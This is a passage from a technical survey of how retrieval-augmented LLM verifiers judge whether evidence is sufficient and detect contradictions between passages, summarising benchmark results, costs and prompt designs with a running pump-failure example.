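Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) created the near misses in *RefusalBench* by taking questions that leading models had answered correctly and having language models alter the question or the passages in one of six ways. One alteration removes a necessary fact, such as the name of a chief executive. Another leaves the evidence at the wrong level of detail, as when the question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries. A third makes the question ask about a company's "Mars division" when the company has none.

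Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier on questions the models should have refused to answer. With one passage, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best score was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1. These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure.

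Outdated evidence is hard to spot even when the newer text is available. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), seven LLM judges reviewed answers that relied on a clause that a later version had replaced. When shown both versions, the judges recognised that the old clause was no longer in force in 0 to 34 of 42 cases, depending on the judge. Adding a line with the clause's status helped four judges identify 14 to 25 more cases each but made little difference to the other three. It is often impossible to tell from a clause's text whether it is still in force, so a verifier may need this information from outside the passage.

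Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, describe a question that falsely assumed Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. Their system, built on the small 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, found material about the 2022 win and confirmed a second one, although 2022 was his first. The system did worse than the same model without retrieval on 65 of 650 questions, and errors of this type contributed to about 14 of those losses.

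### Faulty and sound verdicts on passages A and B

These invented verdicts on the engineer's question show what over-inference looks like in practice.

| Passage | Faulty verdict | Sound verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Sufficient. The pumps performed reliably in the field, so almost none failed in the trial." | "Insufficient. The passage gives no number of failures, and it does not say that 'in the field' means the 2025 trial." |
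| B | "Sufficient. The failure share for Model K is 2%." | "Insufficient. The 2% comes from laboratory runs, and nothing shows that the field trial had the same result." |

The faulty verdict on A treats a favourable description as a low failure rate. The faulty verdict on B omits the words "in laboratory runs", which changes what the 2% measures. The two passages can also mislead together, because a low failure rate in the laboratory fits well with reliable performance in the field.

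### Deciding when the evidence is missing

One way to measure over-inference is to remove the evidence and see whether the verifier still reaches a decision. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim had two packets of the same size, usually eight passages. One mixed the evidence that annotators had collected for the claim with passages written for other claims. The other contained only passages written for other claims, chosen for their similar wording. A judge could call the claim supported or refuted, report conflicting evidence, or say there was not enough information.

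A judge with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 of the 300 claims when the annotated evidence was withheld, calling 32 refuted and 11 supported. A 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family decided 21.

These decisions were not random. The 9B judge's verdict matched the reference label in 27 of its 43 cases, and the 27B judge's in 17 of its 21. Some passages from other claims may have helped, or the models may have learned the answers in training. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore do not treat every decision as an error, but for a gate, a correct guess from stored knowledge is still a false pass.

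Models can do much worse when the remaining evidence is about the right case. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) used 16 files from accident and defect investigations, half of which lacked the evidence needed to close the case. Qwen3.5-9B left none of those eight cases open. When it could read each file all at once, it closed all 16. In one file with evidence removed, it settled on a cause from warranty counts alone.

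*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) shows which gaps in evidence are easiest to miss. The researchers removed words, phrases or whole sentences from evidence that three models had used to judge claims correctly. The models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are small by today's standards. Human annotators then decided whether the remaining text was still enough in a sample of 3,000 cases: 1,000 where all three models kept their verdict, 1,000 where all three switched to "not enough information", and 1,000 where they disagreed.

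| What the models did | Cases where people found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|
| All three still judged it sufficient | 430 of 1,000 |
| The models disagreed | 823 of 1,000 |
| All three judged it insufficient | 972 of 1,000 |

A unanimous verdict of "sufficient" was therefore much less reliable than a unanimous verdict of "insufficient". This is partly because most of the edited evidence in the test really was insufficient. But even when the models all agreed that the evidence was sufficient, they were wrong 43% of the time.

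The models detected a missing date most often, in 63% of cases, and a missing adverbial modifier least often, in 21%. Adverbial modifiers describe how, where or when something happened, and losing one can make a precise statement vague. When the researchers removed a whole sentence, 69% of the unanimous "sufficient" verdicts were wrong, compared with 26% when they removed only a word or phrase. A removed sentence often connects other facts, and the models already had difficulty combining sentences.

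Verifiers judge vague, proxy or partial evidence "sufficient" in three main ways: they fill the gaps from stored knowledge, treat shared words as support, or assume a link that the text does not state.

### Filling the gap from stored knowledge

A verifier already biased toward an answer can wrongly judge that the passages support it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The model judges a claim and cites the sentences it relied on, a program deletes those sentences, and the model judges the claim again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. If the verdict depended on the evidence, it should soon change to "not enough information".

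They measure the first reaction with

IS = 1 − a₁/a₀

where a₀ is the share of claims for which the model gives the original correct label, and a₁ is that share after the first deletion. If a model goes from 90% to 63%, its score is 0.30, which means that it kept most of its verdicts without the sentences it had cited for them. A score of 1 means that it kept none.

In one example, the program removed the evidence sentence establishing that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Llama 3 8B still called the claim supported, citing a different sentence that did not establish it. Keeping a verdict isn't always a mistake, because a text may state the same fact twice. That could explain some of the verdicts kept in the first round, but the models continued to give verdicts in later rounds. Deng and colleagues conclude that the off-the-shelf models they tested relied more on stored knowledge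 than on the evidence.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) offers similar evidence. When the researchers masked the names in 2,554 claims, the model recognised only 13.1% of the supported claims as supported, down from 42.1%. Masked claims are harder to check, so lost information may explain part of the drop. The model also rejected more of the false claims, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points and did not reflect the size of the change.

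A company's internal documents offer some protection here, since no public model learned the Model K results in training. But a model may still have learned what failure rates are typical for industrial pumps, and 2% would look reasonable.

### Taking shared words for support

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which some model calls propose quotations and another call, the auditor, judges what they establish. One claim, tested with its annotated evidence withheld, was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Two calls to the 9B model quoted a passage as refuting this claim, and a 9B auditor agreed. The passage, written for an unrelated news story, said that a statement came from a prank website called React 365, and it shared only the number 365 with the claim. A 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

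Studies of relevance labels show that this weakness has been widespread. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models available in mid-2024 on 4,222 pairs of query and passage. People judged 33% of the passages relevant. The five strongest models labelled between 31% and 84% relevant, depending on the model and the prompt, and in most cases their figure was well above the human one. People agreed with at least 82% of these models' "irrelevant" labels, but with between 39% and 69% of their "relevant" labels.

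To test the effect of shared words directly, the researchers inserted the query into strings of random words and into passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of the random-word passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o was the most resistant to the inserted queries. The difference was much smaller in natural passages, where those that GPT-4o wrongly called relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected.

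Later results differ on how much of this remains. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found it in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a relevant-or-not scale, the models rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than people had, and 2% to 11% lower. Inserting the query into an irrelevant passage still affected the labels, as did padding a low-relevance passage without changing its meaning. The models were about as confident in their wrong "relevant" labels as in their correct ones, so raising the confidence threshold would have removed few of the errors.

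In contrast, *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found no strong association between wrong "relevant" labels and the number of query words in a document, and found that more capable models called fewer documents relevant. Its design was different because it used documents that a search had already ranked highly, most of which probably share many words with the query anyway. It seems that ordinary repetition of query words is a modest problem for stronger models, while inserted queries can still fool small ones. All these rates are for relevance, so they do not carry over directly to a gate that judges sufficiency.

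### Which links may a verifier supply?

A verifier has to make some inferences. Passage C states that 9 of 250 pumps failed but doesn't give the percentage, which the verifier can calculate as 3.6% without any new fact about the trial. A useful test is whether the answer could be false even if the passage were true. The share must be 3.6% if 9 of 250 pumps failed, whereas a 2% failure rate in the laboratory is compatible with almost any rate in the field.

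The Acme example is harder. "Mira was born in Alder" does not establish that Mira was born in France, so the example includes a third passage to supply the link. If the town were Lyon, most readers would accept the answer without it, because they know Lyon is in France. Models also infer links that general knowledge would not justify. When asked who had held a position during certain years, Haque and colleagues' system inferred the role from nearby biographical details instead of reporting that it had no evidence for those years.

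*LLMpedia* (2026) has its verifier mark a claim as supported if the evidence states it or if it "follows directly" from the evidence. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is always "insufficient", never "refuted". The rule for missing evidence is clear enough to apply consistently, but the verifier still has to decide what follows directly.

People also disagree about whether partial evidence is enough. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge labelled the claim as supported, as did the dataset's annotators. The 27B judge labelled it as lacking enough information, because nothing connected those names to the event.

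The claim could be false even if the passage is true, because two other men might have done the same thing and received the same sentence. That is very unlikely, so the annotators' reading is sensible. But the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger model followed it more literally. Which verdict is better depends on the purpose, and a newspaper about to print the names should want the strict one. Atanasova and colleagues found that avoiding common knowledge was also one of the hardest parts of the task for their annotators, even though the instructions told them not to use it.

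### Good evidence blocked by strict wording

A stricter judge can also reject good evidence. On the packets that included the annotated evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues' 27B judge answered "not enough information" for 151 of the 300 claims and the 9B judge did so for 93, although this was the reference label for only 45. Of the 105 claims that the evidence supported, the 27B judge recognised 44 as supported and the 9B judge 72.

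GPT-4o showed an extreme version of this in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Some of the answerable questions contained a slight ambiguity that a competent reader could resolve.

Rules that a program applies after the verdict can also block good evidence. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and three passages put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three judges correctly called the claim refuted. In the procedure with quotations and an auditor, the proposing models and the auditor also agreed that the figures refuted it. But a rule required any time period attached to a numerical comparison to appear in the claim, and this claim gave none, so the procedure abstained.

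*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* counts such cases in a setting where the evidence was easy to find. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have called supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the judge had received the complete evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of these, and validation rules overturned its decision on the other 18. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

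Some of the overturned decisions were faulty. For one claim about Labor Day, the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but gave "supported" in the verdict field. The rule caught the inconsistency, but the system then discarded good evidence when it could have asked the judge again.

### How much the remedies help

Pavlíček and colleagues' study includes the same 300 claims with and without their evidence, which allows a direct comparison of two remedies, a larger judge and the quotation procedure. In the quotation procedure, a program checks that each quotation is genuine, and the auditor is not shown whether the proposing model offered it as support or refutation.

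| Checker | Claims decided with evidence withheld | Correct verdicts with evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 | 186 |
| Quotations, 9B auditor | 38 | 164 |
| Quotations, 27B auditor | 25 | 153 |
| 27B judge | 21 | 156 |

Quoting the deciding words made little difference when the same small model did the auditing, and the drop from 43 to 38 could be due to chance. React 365 shows why, since the quotation was genuine but the auditor misread what it established. A 27B auditor produced a clear reduction, but the same 27B model produced a slightly larger one as a plain judge.

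Every reduction in unsupported decisions came with fewer correct verdicts on good evidence. The larger judge mostly decided less often, and was not much better at telling adequate evidence from inadequate evidence. This may not hold for other models or prompts, because the researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model and ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning turned off. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, neither greater size nor extended reasoning improved refusals.

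A more expensive verifier cannot make up for information it never receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared how well three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, could tell whether a source supported a claim. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on good claims and its accuracy on bad claims, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. A gate that strips titles and dates from passages creates a similar problem, because the verifier can no longer tell a final report from an interim one.

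Kumar and colleagues also tested typed requirements, a structured list of what an answer must satisfy that defines what counts as an error. They gave a judge 166 answers from RAGTruth with every combination of the question, the source and the requirements, and calculated each input's average contribution across all the orders in which it could be added. The requirements removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer but did not help the judge find more errors. Seeing the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points.

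This test used finished answers, so it is only indirect evidence about a gate. A false complaint about a good answer corresponds to a false block, and a missed error corresponds to a false pass. If this comparison holds, typed requirements should reduce false blocks, but there is no sign yet that they stop near misses. More detail can also increase false alarms. On a different task, giving the judge a list of 25 error types helped it find 7.7 points more errors but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

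Requiring citations had a smaller effect in the same study. When the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found dropped by only half a percentage point. The benefit is again mostly fewer false complaints about good answers.

There is less evidence for naming the exact fact required. In the closest test, Kumar and colleagues asked the judge whether a response met every constraint in its instructions, instead of whether it was good. Complaints about constraints that the response had actually met fell from 55.3% to 40.5%. Jain and Garimella got a much larger gain on FaithEval by requiring explicit matches, but the labels in that dataset were themselves literal.

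Training on examples with the evidence removed addresses false passes more directly. Atanasova and colleagues used it to improve their models' detection of insufficient evidence by up to 17.8 F1 points, and ordinary fact-checking also improved slightly. Deng and colleagues trained a model on each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct verdict, and once with the supporting sentences removed and "not enough information" as the target. Across four datasets, these models depended more on the evidence than models with standard training.

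Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, the untrained model closed every case, complete or incomplete. A trained model that read each file all at once left 58.3% of the incomplete cases open, but it closed only 62.5% of the complete ones.

An operator who cannot train a verifier can at least write a prompt that is strict about scope and lenient about wording. For the pump manufacturer, it might read:

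> The evidence must give the share of Model K pumps that failed in the complete 2025 field trial, or the counts needed to calculate it. Do not accept figures from another test, model or period, or from an interim report. You may do arithmetic, and you may use a document's title and date to work out what a passage refers to. Quote the words that establish each point.

This wording should exclude A, B and D and accept C, even if the name "Model K" appears only in the report's title. None of these studies tested this combination. The manufacturer could test it by running the same questions once with the deciding passage and once without it, then counting the false blocks in the first run and the false passes in the second.

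## How contradictions between passages are detected

A model prompted to check for the failure count in the complete 2025 field trial will accept either passage C, which reports that 9 of 250 pumps failed, or passage E, the outside audit, which counted 15. Each passage is sufficient by itself, so a gate that only checks for the required facts may stop at the first one it processes. It has to compare the passages with each other to detect the contradiction.

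### One document, two documents or three

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) groups contradictions by the number of documents involved. For an example with three documents, suppose the search also returns passages F and G, which are about the pumps' seals.

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-contradiction (one document) | A trial report gives 9 failures in its summary and lists 11 in its appendix |
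| Pair contradiction (two documents) | C counts 9 failures in the trial; E counts 15 |
| Conditional contradiction (three documents) | C: 9 pumps failed in the trial. F: every pump in the trial had the new seal. G: no pump with the new seal has ever failed |

Any two of C, F and G can be true together, but all three cannot. If C and G are true, the pumps that failed must have had older seals, which F rules out.

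Larger groups can have the same problem. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, describe a chain of yes-or-no facts in which each claim specifies whether two neighbouring facts match, and the last claim links the final fact back to the first. Reversing any single claim makes a consistent chain inconsistent, or vice versa. A system that checks only pairs or triples can therefore approve every part of a long chain that is inconsistent as a whole. Retrieved passages probably seldom form such long chains, but shorter ones like C, F and G are easy to imagine.

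Even a conflict between two passages may take several reasoning steps to detect, because it may appear only when facts are combined. In an example from *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025), one text places the municipality of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. The other states that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. The verifier has to combine these last two facts to detect the conflict with the first text.

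### The cost of checking 20 passages

If each document, pair or triple gets its own model call, the number of calls grows quickly.

| What one call covers | Calls for N passages | 5 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | N | 5 | 20 |
| A pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | 190 |
| A triple | N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 | 10 | 1,140 |
| The whole set | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 190 pair checks also process far more text than the single call, since each passage appears in 19 of them. In *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs of policy clauses in 73 seconds, with ten requests running at once. At that speed 190 pairs would take about 28 seconds, which is too long for most live questions.

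Sending only the doubtful pairs of passages to a language model can save money. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to turn each passage, together with the question, into a list of numbers, and a classifier then compares the lists for each pair. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, judges the pair instead. The researchers tested this on 500 questions with five passages each, or 5,000 pairs in total. GPT-4o had inserted conflicts into the passages for three quarters of the questions.

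| Detector | Accuracy | Cost of 5,000 pairs | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on every pair | 95.1% | $34.00 | 2,340 ms |
| Two stages | 90.8% | $12.80 | 845 ms |
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | $0 | 120 ms |

The classifier settled 73% of the pairs, and the two stages together cost 62% less than using the language model for every pair. At these rates, checking 190 pairs would cost $0.49 per question instead of $1.29. But the error rate nearly doubled, from 4.9% to 9.2%, and the language model added only 1.6 points to the accuracy of the free classifier. This is probably because a pair never reaches the language model when the classifier is confident and wrong. For detecting conflicts, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 92.1%, a recall of 85.6% and an F1 of 88.7%. The same classifier's F1 fell to 83.4% on AmbigQA, where the conflicts come from ambiguous questions and were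 not inserted deliberately.

Contradictions can also be detected before anyone asks a question. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) check each piece of a document when a user uploads it, comparing it only with similar pieces from other files. In their test, 860 pieces led to 617 comparisons. The similarity filter missed only one of 211 conflicting pieces, but the conflicting documents were near-copies. Of 190 real contradictions between differently worded Wikipedia passages, 15.8% fell below the similarity threshold, so the verifier would never have compared them.

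### Entailment models and language models on pairs

An entailment model can also compare two passages. It takes little compute to run, but its only input is the two texts. Sami and colleagues compared one with GPT-5.1 on workplace policies from a local government and a university, after inserting 100 contradictions into the government's policies and 50 into the university's. A search that used less compute had already picked out the suspicious pairs, so every verifier checked the same ones.

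| Verifier | Government: found / false alarms | University: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base, an entailment model | 62 / 41 | 38 / 74 |
| GPT-5.1, the two clauses alone | 81 / 29 | 43 / 29 |
| GPT-5.1, with five clauses either side | 76 / 5 | 43 / 6 |

(The false alarms leave out pairs in which an inserted clause happened to match an unrelated real one.)

Showing the verifier the surrounding clauses removed most of the false alarms, but it also led the verifier to miss five contradictions in the government's policies and none in the university's. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next, so a clause can look contradictory when read on its own. Two leave rules may also seem to conflict when they apply to different staff. Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course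 of action would satisfy both. A gate that cuts documents into short passages loses much of the text it would need to apply this test. Giving the verifier tools to search for more context did not help. On the government's policies, the best such design had an F1 of 0.690, compared with 0.840 when the verifier was simply given the neighbouring clauses.

Real passages also contain many claims, and perhaps only one is in dispute. Zahweh and colleagues tested how this affects GPT-4o-mini by placing one false claim among up to five true ones. Recall barely changed, from 85.3% with the false claim alone to 84.3% with five true ones added. Precision fell from 92.1% to 81.9%, because a longer passage gives the model more chances to flag a contradiction that isn't there.

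They also wrote a second prompt, which was meant to be stricter. It required the same entity, the same period, the same attribute and mutually exclusive values. On single sentences it was no stricter in practice, and on the longest passages its recall dropped to 52.0%. The researchers' explanation is that the format commits the model to a single pair of claims, which may be the wrong pair. A prompt that avoids this might read:

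> List every point on which both passages make a claim about the same thing, the same measure and the same period. For each point, copy the two claims and decide whether both can be true. Report a contradiction if any pair of claims cannot both be true.

None of these studies tested that wording. It would not fix the cases where GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified a difference in one name or number between two passages but classified it as immaterial. The model's stated confidence did not help separate good verdicts from bad ones, since it was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every conflict reported on the single-sentence tests.

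### Reading the whole set in one call

Gokul and colleagues tested the method that needs the least computation, in which a language model receives all the documents together and outputs whether they contain conflicting information. They built 1,867 sets from HotpotQA documents, using Claude 3 Sonnet to write the contradictions. Of these, 700 had no contradiction, 491 had a self-contradiction, 356 a pair contradiction and 320 a conditional one. They tested four models from 2024, each with a basic prompt and with the same prompt plus an instruction to think step by step.

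| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | basic | 0.901 | 0.296 | 0.539 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | step by step | 0.951 | 0.566 | 0.710 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | basic | 0.913 | 0.036 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | step by step | 0.948 | 0.344 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | basic | 0.916 | 0.535 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | step by step | 0.987 | 0.198 | 0.497 |
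| Llama 3.1 8B | basic | 0.812 | 0.010 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | step by step | 0.699 | 0.301 | 0.482 |

Even the best combination of model and prompt missed 43% of the contradictions. With the basic prompt, the smallest model almost always answered "no", and its accuracy of 0.380 is about what always answering "no" would get. Step-by-step prompting improved the accuracy of three models but cut the recall of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.535 to 0.198, so an operator cannot assume it will help.

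The precision is high partly because 63% of the sets in the test contained a contradiction. Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step prompting wrongly reported a contradiction in about 5% of the sets that had none. If only one set in ten contained a contradiction, the same error rates would give a precision of about 56%.

Pair contradictions were the easiest to detect. Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt found 89% of them, but no model found more than 46% of the self-contradictions. Sami and colleagues' verifiers showed the opposite pattern on the government's policies, finding 82% to 94% of self-contradictions and 55% to 59% of contradictions between documents. In their system, an earlier step had already put the two clauses side by side, whereas Gokul and colleagues' models had to find them in the full text. Sami and colleagues had also reworded their pair contradictions to match the second document,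 which made them harder to recognise.

The results for conditional contradictions are less trustworthy. Two expert annotators reviewed 40 of these examples and noticed a conflict in only 17, compared with 84 of 100 self-contradictions and pair contradictions. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign of how subtle their examples are, but some may not be contradictions. In one, the Smith family always takes a tropical vacation in winter, skis every winter, and takes only one vacation a year. These statements are consistent if the family lives near a ski slope. In another, the first two documents are identical as printed, so no third document could make them incompatible. If many of the labels are wrong, they partly explain the models' low recall on this type.

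Newer models given a whole document can make the opposite error and report too many contradictions. Sami and colleagues asked Mistral Large 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick to list every self-contradiction in each policy. Recall was above 90%, but fewer than 14% of the reported contradictions were among those the researchers had inserted. The wording of the task may explain much of the difference, since a request to list contradictions encourages the model to produce some, while a yes-or-no question makes it easy to answer "no". With either wording, the model does all the comparing internally in one call, which saves compute, but the output doesn't show which comparisons it skipped.

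### Testing one claim against every passage

A verifier can avoid comparing every pair by starting from a claim. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a written answer into separate claims and label each passage as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one passage supports it and at least one contradicts it. The severity of the conflict is

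|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

where D⁺ is the set of supporting passages and D⁻ the set of contradicting ones. For the claim "9 of 250 pumps failed in the 2025 field trial", C supports and E contradicts, so the severity is 1/2. A verifier that overlooked the interim date on D would count it as a second contradiction and get 2/3.

If a draft answer makes one claim, checking it against 20 passages takes 20 comparisons, and every conflict found is relevant to the answer. Without a draft, the system has to extract claims from the passages. If each passage contained five claims, checking every claim against the other 19 passages would take 1,900 comparisons. Checking a claim against one passage at a time also misses the conflict among C, F and G, because neither F nor G contradicts the claim by itself.

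Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on 2,293 cases, each consisting of a claim and a set of documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, had 98.0% precision and 90.1% recall. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the dataset, so its true accuracy was probably higher. In another 11, a single document contained statements both for and against the claim. These results are much better than those of the 2024 models that read whole sets, but the task was also easier, because the model knew which claim to check and about half of the conflicts came from false text researchers had added to the documents. Showing the model all the documents at once was faster but often less accurate, because the model tended to merge or overlook contradictory details.

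### Graphs of support and contradiction

Pairwise verdicts are more useful if the system can see how they fit together. Hong, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *EG-RAG*, build an evidence graph, a network in which sentences are the points and the relations between them are the lines. The steps are:

1. Pick the sentences most similar to the question, usually one to three overall, and add the most similar sentence from each document.
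2. Have an entailment model label each pair of selected sentences as support, contradiction or neutral.
3. Give each line the weight w = p·rᵢ·rⱼ, where p is the model's confidence in the label and rᵢ and rⱼ are the two sentences' similarities to the question.
4. Group the sentences connected by the same kind of relation, add up the weights in each group, and pass the groups to the generator along with the question.

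For 20 documents, this selects 20 to 22 sentences, which form 190 to 231 pairs, but an entailment model can process those with far less compute than a large language model would need. The weights give little importance to disagreements unrelated to the question.

On FaithEval-Inconsistent, a test with contradictory contexts, the graph raised the share of exactly correct answers from 25.7% to 55.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, and from 31.9% to 67.2% with Claude Sonnet 4. These scores measure answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the graph's lines were. Replacing the entailment model with a prompted GPT-4o-mini lowered the scores slightly on all three benchmarks. Sami and colleagues found a clear advantage for language models, but their models were mostly larger and judged policy clauses whose meaning depended on the surrounding text.

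An error in one line can mislead the whole group. In Hong and colleagues' own illustration, the question is when Pluto became a dwarf planet. The graph marks "Pluto had long been known as the ninth planet" as contradicting its 2006 reclassification, although both are true.

A graph of pairs also cannot show a conflict that arises only among three passages, so C, F and G would have no contradiction line between them. He and colleagues address this by asking a language model whether groups of claims are consistent. If it judges the full set inconsistent, the system splits the set in half and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the system keeps one half fixed while it removes claims from the other, then swaps them. It ends with a minimal conflict, a group that becomes consistent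 if any one claim is removed. With an error-free judge, finding a conflict among k of n claims takes on the order of k log n calls. For three claims out of 20, that is perhaps a dozen or two, compared with 1,140 to test every triple. But if the model wrongly judges the full set consistent, as Gokul and colleagues' models often did, the system doesn't search for a conflict at all.

### Contradictions that take several steps

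Lee and colleagues built *MAGIC* to test how well models follow chains of facts. They took small networks of facts from Wikidata, had OpenAI's o3-mini change some facts to create a conflict, and had GPT-4o-mini turn the original and altered versions into two passages. People filtered out trivial or incoherent cases. Of the 1,080 that remained, 492 involve a direct contradiction and 588 take several steps to detect. A pair can contain up to four conflicts. Five models, all from 2023 or 2024, had to report the conflict and then locate it.

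| Model | Noticed a conflict | Located every conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9% | 37.9% |
| o1 | 68.1% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.9% | 17.4% |

Models did worse on multi-step conflicts than on direct ones, especially when they had to locate the conflict. Extra conflicts made it easier to detect that something was wrong but harder to find every instance. A gate must locate the conflict before it can fetch a newer version of the right document.

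The ranking is tentative, partly because every case contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would get full marks for detection. This favours models that report conflicts readily over o1, which often answered "no conflict" when a case was ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini had written the passages, which may have helped it, and Llama gave no answer in 47.4% of its runs. Prompting the models to work through the comparison in stages improved detection by up to 39% over asking a yes-or-no question.

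### Contradictions that nobody inserted

Most of these tests use contradictions that a person or a model wrote for the purpose, and these can be easier to detect than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, raters found that 34% of 50 inserted contradictions did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences. Every review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

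In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues collected 955 statements from Wikipedia, 331 of which contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and compared three ways of using GPT-4o to find the contradictions. The three methods scored similarly on a scale where 0.5 is chance: 0.730 for reading all the retrieved passages together, 0.722 for judging them one at a time, and 0.751 for an agent that could run further searches.

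More than half of these real contradictions were numerical. In 23% of the total, the numbers differed by exactly one, and they were often years. The systems raised false alarms over different people with the same name, rounded figures and statements about different periods. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by first filtering for statements that looked likely to be inconsistent.

Zahweh and colleagues got similar results on real Wikipedia contradictions. GPT-4o-mini found 67.4% of them overall, 75.2% of the explicit ones, and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. The whole system would have caught 59.5%, because the similarity filter would have dropped some of the pairs.

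There is less evidence for newer models. In Liu and colleagues' test, which uses web pages about contentious questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 93.5% of the conflicts and wrongly reported one in 13 of the 79 cases that had none. Most of these conflicts are differences of opinion, and the model was again given a claim to check. Sami and colleagues ran their system on unaltered policies and confirmed five contradictions. In one, two volumes of the US Defense Department's personnel rules differ on whether military spouses or people on a re-employment list get priority in hiring. The method can therefore find real contradictions, but nobody knows how many it missed.

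Contradictions seem to be much harder to detect in full research papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found 13 contradictions within papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one of them, and the other models found none. Some models also found real contradictions that the evaluator had missed. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

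### What a clean verdict leaves open

A verifier can miss a contradiction. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions. At that rate, and with the error rates of Claude 3 Sonnet in Gokul and colleagues' best result, a finding of no contradiction would lower the chance that one exists from 25% to about 13%. With a verifier that had 90% recall and the same false-alarm rate, the chance would fall to about 3%.

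Even a perfect verifier can only compare the passages that the search returns. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, contradict something else in Wikipedia. If a search returned only the supporting passages for one of these claims, the verifier would miss the contradiction.

Agreement between passages is also weak evidence if they share a source. Suppose the search misses the audit in E and returns C, along with a press release and a sales brochure that both copied their figure from C. All three give 9 failures out of 250, but only one person counted the pumps. If that count was wrong, all three passages are wrong, and there is no contradiction to find. There is also none to find when someone has written false passages to agree with each other. To tell repetition from confirmation, the gate would need the source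 of each figure, which is often missing from the passages.

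## What to do with a conflict: resolve it, report it or withhold the answer

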